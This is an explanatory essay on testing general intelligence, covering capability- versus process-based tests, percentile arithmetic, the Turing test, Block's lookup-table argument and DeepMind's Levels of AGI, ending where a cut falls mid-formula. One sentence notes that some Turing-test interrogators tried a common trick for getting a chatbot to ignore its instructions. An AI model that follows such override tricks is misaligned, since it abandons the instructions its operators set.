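# Testing general intelligence by capability or by process, and ranking open-ended work by human percentile

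## Two questions about measuring general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system at least as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technologies, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001 on. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, reviews nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, and notes that many definitions do not specify which tasks count or which people set the standard.

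Those gaps have become more awkward now that companies claim to be close to AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its new model Astra. Musser's *Scientific American* article from the same month, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, collects the views of researchers who disagree about what would qualify. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text), because they could do many things they had not been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Bach cares about what the systems needed in order to learn, as well as what they can do.

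Suppose someone gives a program the accounts of 100 small businesses. Each set contains exactly one wrong entry, and the program finds it in 90 of the 100. Does it matter how the program found the errors? How does its score compare with people's?

Finding the errors is a non-physical task, meaning one that needs no robot body, and most definitions of AGI cover only such tasks. It also has a right answer. Writing the owner of the business a letter about what to do next is non-physical too, but it is an open-ended task because many different letters would be acceptable and no agreed rule ranks them. A capability is something a system can reliably do, and a process is how the system does it or how it became able to. A capability-based test scores only what the system achieves, while the outcome of a process-based test depends at least partly on how the system reached its results or acquired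 the skill.

### What "process" can mean

Some people who think process matters mean that a system should think as a person does, or that it should be conscious. The philosopher John Searle coined the phrase "strong AI" for the view, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI, partly because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine has it. That is a good reason to leave consciousness out of a test, but it doesn't settle whether consciousness has anything to do with intelligence.

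A tester can measure a weaker kind of human-likeness from a program's behaviour. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) separate "human-level" performance, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which also shows their pattern of errors and uncertainty. A program that checks accounts could be human-level if it missed as many wrong entries as most bookkeepers do, even if every bookkeeper would spot the ones it missed. To be human-like, it would have to miss the same entries they do. Ying and colleagues think human-likeness matters most for judgements such as whether a joke is funny, and they suspect that copying human mistakes would do harm in tasks like theorem proving.

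Process can also mean the internal mechanism, the steps that lead from the accounts to the answer, whether or not a person would take them. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and from the physical parts that carry the procedure out. Two programs can solve the same problem by different procedures. One might recompute the totals and look for the entry that breaks them, while the other relies on the fact that wrong entries in these accounts tend to be round numbers. Both might score 90, but the second would probably fail on the accounts of a business whose owner rounds everything.

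So the mechanism can matter even to someone who cares only about results, because it helps to predict results that nobody has tested yet. But the mechanism need not be human. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use addition as an example. A system that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table (the Turing test has long faced a related objection about lookup tables). But a system with a general method for adding would be competent even if no human adds that way.

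Bach's complaint is about how a system acquired its skill, not about consciousness or mechanism. A trainee bookkeeper might reach 90 out of 100 after a few months and a few dozen ledgers, while a program might need millions of ledgers. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* argues similarly that people work with far less memory, computing power and training material than machines, so efficiency should help decide which of two equally capable systems is more intelligent. It concedes that nobody has a clear way to adjust for efficiency.

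A business owner who just wants correct accounts could reply that she doesn't care how the program learned to do them. This seems right as long as the job stays the same. If the tax rules change, a program that needs millions of examples may be unable to do the job for a while. A tester can check this directly by giving the program the new rules and a few worked cases, then scoring its work. This treats learning as one more capability, and Morris and colleagues require an AGI to be able to learn new skills, even though they want definitions to ignore processes. The test becomes process-based when the amount of practice affects the score, for example when two programs end up equally accurate and the one that needed fewer examples gets the higher mark.

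### From performance to capability

The program's 90 correct answers are a performance, and a tester has to infer a capability from them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability to do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". A tester can't observe this in any finite test, because the definition concerns what would happen on all sorts of occasions, most of which never come up.

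The inference can go wrong in both directions. Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who lacks the knowledge but passes by cheating with one who has the knowledge but fails because of nerves. Psychologists call the nervous student's knowledge "competence", as distinct from performance. Test conditions can hide competence in other ways too. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may ignore a mark on its face because it doesn't care about the mark. A bilingual child may stumble in a vocabulary test because the word from her other language comes to mind first. A student may fail at a sum in his head but get it right at once with pen and paper.

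With software, the causes of failure are often more mundane. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and mistakes in extracting the answer as reasons not to conclude from one failed item that a capability is missing. Our program might write "line fourteen" where the scoring software looks for "14". It might also fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday with the same accounts.

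These allowances need a limit, because a tester who can explain away every failure will never conclude that a system lacks a capability. The tester can reasonably change the conditions one at a time, such as by rewording the question, allowing more time, or accepting answers in any format. If the system still fails after each change, that is much better evidence of a missing capability than a single wrong answer.

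A system can pass a test without having the capability, as a cheating student does. In AI testing this happens most often through contamination, which means that developers trained the system on the test questions, their answers, or close copies of either. If the 100 sets of accounts came from a textbook with solutions at the back, and the program's training text included that textbook, then a score of 90 out of 100 may show only that the program retained most of the solutions. *Just aware enough* (2026) points to Harding and Sharadin's condition of non-coincidence, which rules out successes that come from memorising or gaming the test. The obvious remedy for contamination is to write new accounts after training has ended.

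Someone who judges a system by capability alone can still worry about contamination. Contamination is a fact about how the system got its answers, but it matters to them because the system may do worse on unseen accounts. They are using the process as evidence of what the system can do. A process-based test goes further and makes the process part of what the system has to get right.

A test also needs construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after. *Machine Psychology* (2023) frames this as whether seeing a certain behaviour reliably implies the underlying trait. If the 100 accounts make up a test of "bookkeeping", the test leaves out much of what bookkeeping involves, such as noticing that an invoice is missing. An employer can probably still use it to test people, because people who are good at finding wrong entries tend to be decent at the rest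 of the job. Millière and Rathkopf warn that psychological tests rest on background assumptions of this kind about how humans typically work, and that nobody can take them for granted with a language model. The same test can therefore be quite valid for people and much less valid for a program.

### What a percentile requires

The usual way to judge a score is to compare it with human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which describes a later Google DeepMind framework, treats human capabilities as a key reference point for both how well and how broadly a system performs. Some of the field's founders put less weight on this comparison. Goertzel, who expects machines to go well beyond human ability, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

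A percentile is the percentage of a stated group of people, called the reference population, that a performance exceeds. If the program outscores 70 percent of bookkeepers with 90 correct answers, it is at the 70th percentile of bookkeepers. Changing the reference population can change the percentile greatly.

Suppose that 10 percent of adults know bookkeeping and that everyone else does worse at it than any of them. Take 1,000 adults, 100 of whom are bookkeepers in this sense. The median bookkeeper outperforms the 900 who lack the skill and 50 of the 100 who have it, or 950 people in all. In general, if $s$ is the share of adults with the skill and $P_{\text{skilled}}$ is the fraction of skilled adults that a performance exceeds, then

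$$P_{\text{all}} = (1 - s) + s \cdot P_{\text{skilled}}$$

and here $0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.95$. The median skilled adult is at the 95th percentile of all adults.

The choice of comparison group matters when percentiles are given labels. Levels of AGI sets the threshold for "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and for "expert" at the 90th. A program that performs like the median bookkeeper is therefore "competent". If the same thresholds applied to all adults, the program would be "expert" even though it found no more errors. By the same formula, a program that beats exactly 90 percent of all adults in this example beats no bookkeepers.

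Morris and colleagues avoid the worst of this by counting only adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares a system with people who are literate and fluent in English. This helps, but it leaves open how much skill is enough. Fluent adults include both professional writers and people who seldom write more than a shopping list, so a system at the group's median could be far below the median professional. The arithmetic above also depended on a clean break between people who have the skill and people who don't. Bookkeeping may come close to having one, but giving good advice surely doesn't, since many people with no training do it better than some paid advisers.

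A percentile requires a common task as well as a population. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and algorithms the same trials, and recruiting an adequate sample of people who are new to the task. The conditions also matter. If the bookkeepers worked on paper under a time limit while the program had a spreadsheet, the percentile would reflect equipment as well as skill. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have their usual tools, including AI tools.

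A percentile also needs a rule that puts the results in order. Counting wrong entries found is such a rule. For the letter of advice there is none, and an official answer key doesn't always supply a good one. Ying and colleagues recruited 117 people to judge items from nine AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), each with one official answer per item. On average people agreed with the official answer 69.7 percent of the time. On a benchmark about telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones they agreed 45 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. One could still compute percentiles from that key, but they would rank people by how closely they agree with whoever wrote it, and it isn't clear that this has much to do with social understanding. (The researchers picked these benchmarks because most of them deal with subjective judgements, so the figures say nothing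 about, for example, mathematics.)

Finally, the measurement has to be precise enough to separate neighbouring ranks. A program that finds 90 percent of errors in the long run will typically find between 84 and 96 in a particular set of 100. If most bookkeepers also score within that range, luck alone could move the program from near the bottom of the group to near the top. The number of people tested also matters, especially for high ranks. Among 100 randomly chosen bookkeepers, one on average will beat a performance at the 99th percentile, and in more than a third of such samples nobody will, so a tester cannot tell the 99th percentile from the best performance in the world.

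### Rank or mastery

Educational testers faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. James Popham, a specialist in educational measurement, describes it in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews by comparing each one with earlier trainees. Their scores were well spread out, so the difference between the 98th percentile and the 30th was meaningful, and the armed forces had a limited number of places to fill. Later, Glaser worked on teaching materials that their developers revised until practically every student learned the content. Nearly everyone then scored close to the maximum, so ranking the students against each other was pointless.

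In 1963 Glaser proposed a different way to interpret test scores. A norm-referenced score gives a person's rank among other people. A criterion-referenced score shows which defined tasks or standards a person has met, regardless of how others did. In Popham's example, a class spends the year on 250 hard words and then takes a spelling test on a representative sample of them. A student who gets 90 percent right has mastered about 90 percent of the 250 words. The same student might be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how the others did. Popham insists that the difference lies in the interpretation, not the test, since the same answers can yield both kinds of score.

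The bookkeeping program's 90 out of 100 is already a criterion-referenced score if the accounts are a fair sample of some range of accounts that the tester can describe. The score doesn't change when bookkeepers get better or worse, or when someone decides to compare the program only with certified accountants. But it doesn't show whether 90 is impressive, and its meaning depends on how well the tester describes the range. Popham complains that teachers can't tell what a school test measures when its target is as broad as reading increasingly complex texts closely, and "most cognitive tasks" is much broader.

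A criterion-referenced score gives markers a starting point for judging the letter of advice. They can check whether the letter identifies the incorrect entry, explains how to correct it and mentions the deadline for telling the tax office, without deciding which of two letters is better. But somebody has to write that checklist, and a letter can satisfy every item and still be bad advice.

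## The Turing test and the lookup-table objection

A marker without a good checklist can still talk to the system and judge its replies as they come. Alan Turing based a test of machines on this idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He called it the imitation game, but most people now call it the Turing test.

In the first version of Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In most later versions, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

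Turing wanted the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Settling that question by how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think" would require an opinion poll, which he found absurd. The game at least has a definite result. It also hides the players' looks and voices while letting the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is 100 too low. Turing may have planted the error, since he says later that a machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect accuracy would give it away.

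So a machine may have to hide some of its abilities to pass, and a machine that thinks in an unfamiliar way may fail. Turing accepted this, and claimed only that the objection needn't worry us if a machine does pass. Another objection was that a machine might write sonnets without feeling anything. Turing replied that nobody can observe other people's thoughts either, and that we rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that oral examiners already use this sort of questioning to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

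### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a parrot that no examiner could catch.

Block first makes the test harder to attack. Human judges can be gullible. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that picks out keywords and returns stock phrases, charmed some of its users. Judges can also be prejudiced against a machine whose style seems odd. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stricter standard, under which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody happens to make.

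Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because there are finitely many strings of letters that anyone can type in that time. In Block's thought experiment, a very large team of programmers goes through all these conversations and keeps those in which the second person's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. They store these conversations in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator types another, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

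Block's argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator types is enough for intelligence.
2. The machine with the complete list is logically possible, and it has this capacity.
3. The machine has no intelligence of its own. Every pun it prints is a pun that some programmer thought of earlier.
4. So the capacity is not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

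The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Block supports it with the example of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His play is no evidence that he is clever. Block adds in a note that copying is not quite the problem, since an identical machine that came into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, would be just as unintelligent. He attributes this to the fact that the machine only searches a list. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this explanation and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a behavioural test could in principle detect that lack.

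Block concludes only that at least one way of producing good replies does not count as intelligent, and he leaves open how many others would. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

### How large the table would be

Block considers the obvious complaint that nobody could build this machine. He starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposes "utterly arbitrarily" that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. This gives

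$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations. For comparison, the observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms.

Even a short conversation would require an enormous lookup table. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) assumes that people speak 200 words a minute, that a word has five characters, and that each character carries one bit of information (as much as the result of a coin toss). A minute of talk then carries 1,000 bits, so there are about $2^{1000t}$ different conversations lasting $t$ minutes. That is roughly $10^{301}$ for one minute and $10^{1505}$ for five minutes, the length Turing mentioned. Block's estimate for an hour is almost the same as Shieber's for five minutes because Block allows far fewer words per minute and assumes that a smaller share of word sequences make sense.

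Shieber then calculates how long a conversation the largest imaginable table could cover. He very generously assumes that the table fills the universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across, and that each conversation takes up only one bit. This table could cover conversations of up to about 37 seconds. A universe with ten times the radius would add 0.6 seconds. If the table also has to be close enough for its signals to arrive before the conversation ends, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre could cover less than six seconds.

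### What passing is evidence of

Daniel Dennett raised the problem of size with Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed amending the standard to require that a system reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that this concedes his conclusion, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. But people might not qualify if the system has to avoid that growth altogether, because nobody knows whether human thinking avoids it.

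His main answer is that feasibility is beside the point. Someone who says that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly has made a claim about a concept, and one possible counterexample refutes a claim of this kind. Likewise, if a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. (Block also speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the machine could fit inside a head. His argument seems to be better off without this.)

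Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block is right in principle. But he thinks that passing can still amount to a proof in a slightly weaker sense, one that computer scientists use when a verifier questions a prover at random until the chance of error is negligible. His analogy is a black dartboard with a red region of unknown size. If 75 of 100 randomly thrown darts land in the red, the region very probably covers more than half of the board. In the same way, let a system answer $k$ randomly chosen inputs. If it can really handle no more than half of all inputs, the probability that it gets over three quarters of the sample right is less than

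$$e^{-k/16}$$

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. This takes care of lucky runs. The size calculation takes care of the complete table. A physical system that passes a long enough test must therefore have a general capacity that it didn't get by storing every conversation.

In practice, the weak point is the assumption that interrogators sample at random from all possible conversations. They tend to ask common questions, such as where you live and what you do. A program could store replies to these and evade the rest, and Block suggests such a hybrid, combining a small table with ELIZA's tricks. Shieber's calculation rules out a complete table but sets no comparable limit on a partial one. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how far the interrogators' questions depart from what a programmer would expect.

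With that reservation, Block and Shieber can both be right, because they mostly answer different questions. Block's machine shows that intelligence can't just consist in good replies. A tester with a real system wants to know what its good replies are evidence of, and a machine larger than the universe is not a serious alternative explanation for them. Shieber adds that he has only answered Block, and that some other argument against the test might succeed.

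### Searle's different target

The Chinese room, which John Searle described in 1980, is the best-known candidate for a system that could pass the Turing test without understanding. Searle imagines himself in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces answers that read like a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, since a computer running the program would do nothing that he doesn't do. Many critics reply that the whole system of man, room and rulebook understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

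Block's machine fails because its processing is too simple, and he expressly allows that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. An engineer could in principle add what the machine lacks, and someone who looked inside could see whether it was there. Searle's argument is about understanding, which he thinks no program supplies by itself, however sophisticated its rulebook. Calculations about storage are therefore irrelevant to it. It applies to a capability-based test only if somebody reads the score as a measure of understanding.

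### What happened when people ran the test

Jones and Bergen ran a public Turing test online (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023). Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4, with the best of several prompts, to be human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for ELIZA and 66 percent for real people.

The same researchers then ran a more demanding version, described in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and, to replicate the result, 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

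Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with two prompts. One gave background information and told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The other added the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. They had picked this persona because it did best in an exploratory study. ELIZA and GPT-4o, without the persona, served as baselines. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

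| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators can't tell a system from a person, the system should win about half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more often than that in both groups, and Llama with the persona did not win significantly less often in either. The interrogators correctly picked the human over ELIZA 77 percent of the time, so they could tell some systems from people. If they had not been paying attention, that rate would also have been near 50 percent.

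Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, since interrogators were right in 64 percent of those games, though the undergraduates among them were right in 72 percent, slightly above Turing's limit.

It's less clear that these results have much to do with intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, partly by telling the model to pretend to know less. GPT-4o, which can write working programs, won about as often as ELIZA, which matches keywords. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 percent included small talk. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test measures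 humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence.

They do argue that the models didn't pass through simple tricks alone, because a model has to seem more human than the actual person beside it. This argument is probably weaker than they think. A perfect imitation of a person would win half the time, so a win rate of 73 percent suggests that the persona fitted the interrogators' picture of a human better than the humans did. A system can do that without being good at much else. The interrogators could also have been tougher. They were most accurate when they said something strange to test the response, or tried a common trick for getting a chatbot to ignore its instructions, but few of them did either.

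Still, neither language model can be Block's machine. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they hold about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$ bits. On Shieber's assumptions, a complete table of that size would cover conversations of only about 43 characters, or eight or nine words. The model must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations, though it may well reuse memorised pieces of them.

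### From one conversation to many abilities

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) look beyond a single narrow test in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* that argues from the breadth of what language models can do. It opens with Turing's game and the result of March 2025. It concludes that "by reasonable standards" we already have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and that this intelligence comes in degrees, according to the extracts in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a set of notes on the comment.

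Success across varied tasks is better evidence of intelligence than small talk. As Shieber's dartboard illustrates, the more varied the tasks, the harder it is to explain success by a stock of prepared answers. This doesn't settle how varied the tasks have to be, or how well a system has to do them. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, suggests that the answer to the title question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

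Other critics object that the comparison judges people and language models only by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, and ignores the processes behind them. They say the two cases differ. Our concept of intelligence came from human minds, whose workings we only partly understand, while engineers built the models, and we know that they work by predicting the next piece of text.

The point about prediction shows little by itself, because many different procedures could predict text, some much closer to a lookup table than others. Researchers have to run experiments on the models' reasoning to find out which procedure a model uses.

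The point about where the concept comes from is harder to dismiss. Block borrows a similar idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that words for natural kinds, such as "tiger", refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the standard examples. Something can therefore look exactly like a tiger and not be one. If "intelligence" works this way and human thinking is the standard example, then a language model could behave intelligently without being intelligent. But the critics would have to show that human thinking belongs to a single kind and that the models lack its underlying nature. Otherwise they could be accused of the chauvinism that Block wanted to avoid with his Martians.

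Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics who predict failure just beyond whatever the latest system can do, and who retreat each time it succeeds. This is fair against anyone who keeps making such predictions, but it doesn't apply to Block, because his machine never gives a bad reply and he never predicted that it would. The drawback of his position is that no further success or failure in conversation could count for or against it. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI avoids this problem by following Turing in testing what a machine can do, but it doesn't require the machine to pass for a person.

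## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

By 2023 people were using "AGI" to set research goals, make forecasts and warn of dangers, often meaning different things by it. Morris and colleagues wanted a common scale, like the levels of driving automation that engineers and regulators use. They released their proposal in November 2023 and published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

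### From nine definitions to one principle

"Levels of AGI" reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI or something close to it, starting with the Turing test. Some language models could already pass versions of the test in 2023, and the DeepMind researchers think it often shows how easy people are to fool, so they reject it as a criterion. But they agree with Turing that whether a machine thinks is a separate question from what it can do. They prefer the second question because it is much easier to measure and matters more for the machine's effects on the world. They conclude that a definition of AGI should be about capabilities rather than processes.

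Two of the other definitions, Searle's strong AI and Gubrud's, are at least partly about processes. "Levels of AGI" sets Searle's aside as impractical to test for. Gubrud's requires systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". The paper argues that transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, do well without learning as humans do, so a close resemblance to the brain doesn't seem necessary.

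The remaining six are mostly about what a system can accomplish. Legg and Goertzel define AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million over several months.

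On the resulting principle, an AGI need not think or understand as humans do, have feelings or awareness, or resemble a brain. The fact that most existing definitions concern accomplishments is weak support for this, since most definitions could be wrong. The success of transformers is a bit better as support, because it shows that a system can get some way towards AGI without being like a brain. It can't show that a system could get all the way, since "Levels of AGI" rated the language models of 2023 as only "Emerging AGI", the lowest of its five levels of AI performance.

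The difficulty of measuring processes is a good reason to test capabilities instead, but it may be temporary. In a footnote, Morris and colleagues say that progress in interpretability (research into what happens inside a trained model) may make process-based measures possible, and that future definitions might use them. The reason based on effects is the most likely to last, because even a perfect method for detecting consciousness wouldn't help much in predicting what a system will do to the job market.

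A test of capabilities can score learning as one more capability. "Levels of AGI" requires "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for everything people will want from it. François Chollet's measure of intelligence also takes into account how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill.

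Morris and colleagues treat physical tasks as optional for AGI. Most of the nine definitions leave them out, and robots lagged well behind language models in 2023. However, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen among his five suggested challenges for an AGI. For Morris and colleagues, being able to cook would make a system more general but isn't required for AGI. They also allow that a system might need a body to learn certain things about the world. In that case, the body would be a means of reaching AGI, and a test could still measure only the cognitive results.

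### The tiers

The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
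|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
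| 4: Virtuoso, later Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold | none |

The fourth tier was called "virtuoso" in the 2024 conference version and is renamed "exceptional" in a footnote to the current version, with the same threshold. DeepMind also uses the new name in its safety planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) prepare for Exceptional AGI and leave superintelligence for later work. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. A rough tier may be good enough for this purpose, because they are deciding which dangers to plan for and don't need to certify that any particular system has reached the 99th percentile.

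The comparison group changes along the scale. Level 1 compares a system with unskilled people, Levels 2 to 4 with adults who have the relevant skill, and Level 5 with everyone. At Level 5, Morris and colleagues also include abilities that no human has, such as communicating with animals. They treat a system with such an ability as better than all humans by definition. A percentile of skilled adults is meaningless for these abilities because no adults have them.

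A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on a few. "Levels of AGI" judged the leading language models of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so it rated them as Emerging AGI. We can infer little from this rating about where later models belong.

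It's unclear which tier corresponds to the popular idea of human-level AI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI, at the 50th percentile, best fits many earlier definitions, including Legg's. But they match OpenAI's definition, which concerns replacing human labour, to the 99th percentile. Tiers can help two people who both say "human-level" find out that they mean very different things.

### Do the example placements fit?

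"Levels of AGI" describes its placements as approximate and says that firm ones will need a standard set of tests. It would therefore be unfair to treat the table as a list of measurements, but the examples are useful for checking whether the tier definitions can be applied consistently.

"Levels of AGI" estimates that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator from 2022, is Expert because its images are better than most people can draw. This is the wrong comparison, because most people draw badly and the tier is supposed to compare a system with adults who have the skill. If only 10 percent of adults can draw, a system that beats most people might not beat anyone who can draw. A system at the 90th percentile of those who can draw would beat 99 percent of all adults.

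DALL-E 2 may still deserve the rating. But to confirm it, somebody would have to compare its images with those of skilled illustrators, and it isn't clear how to rank them. One viewer might prefer DALL-E 2's lighting but an illustrator's composition, and another might weigh these differently.

The explanation of why DALL-E 2 isn't in the next tier has a similar problem. Morris and colleagues point to its characteristic mistakes, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers and illegible text. Even an illustrator at the 50th percentile wouldn't make these mistakes, so if they count heavily, they should count against the Expert and Competent ratings too. If they count only a little, because the rest of the picture is so good, it's hard to see why they rule out the 99th percentile in particular. DALL-E 2 has a mixture of strengths and weaknesses that no illustrator has, so its place in the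 ranking depends on how one weighs them against each other.

"Levels of AGI" also says that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, since most users don't know how to write prompts that bring out its best images. Two of the paper's other principles suggest different ways to test this. One is to judge a system's potential rather than its deployment, so that legal or social obstacles to its release don't count against it. The other is ecological validity, which means that tests should resemble the real tasks people care about. A test with expert prompters would measure DALL-E 2's potential, but a test with ordinary users would be closer to how people really use it, and the two could easily give different tiers.

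Deep Blue and AlphaGo seem too low in the table at "at least the 99th percentile". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one in 2016. If a million adults count as skilled at chess, 10,000 of them are at or above the 99th percentile, and hardly any of those would have had a chance against Kasparov. A system that beats the champion does meet the 99th-percentile threshold, but the table has a higher tier for systems that beat everyone.

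One possible defence is that both systems lost a game in those matches, so they didn't outperform their opponents every time. Superhuman would then require never losing, which seems too strict, since even the best player in the world sometimes loses. Chess players deal with this by using Elo ratings, which estimate strength from results over many games.

"Levels of AGI" rates an image generator, DALL-E 2, generously and two game-playing systems harshly. If these ratings are errors, they have different causes. Chess and Go have clear winners, so anyone could correct the game-playing systems' ratings by looking up results. Correcting DALL-E 2's rating would first require deciding what makes one image better than another.

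AlphaFold is an easier case. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and researchers can compare the prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory. Its Superhuman rating therefore rests on a difficult scientific task that has a right answer.

### What "most tasks" leaves open

Morris and colleagues don't offer a benchmark, and they leave open which tasks should count, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required. These choices can change which of two systems gets the higher level.

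Let $\ell_i$ be the level a system reaches on task $i$, out of $n$ tasks. If a general system must reach a level on at least a share $q$ of the tasks, its overall level is

$$L(q) = \max\left\{\ell : \frac{\#\{i : \ell_i \ge \ell\}}{n} \ge q\right\}$$

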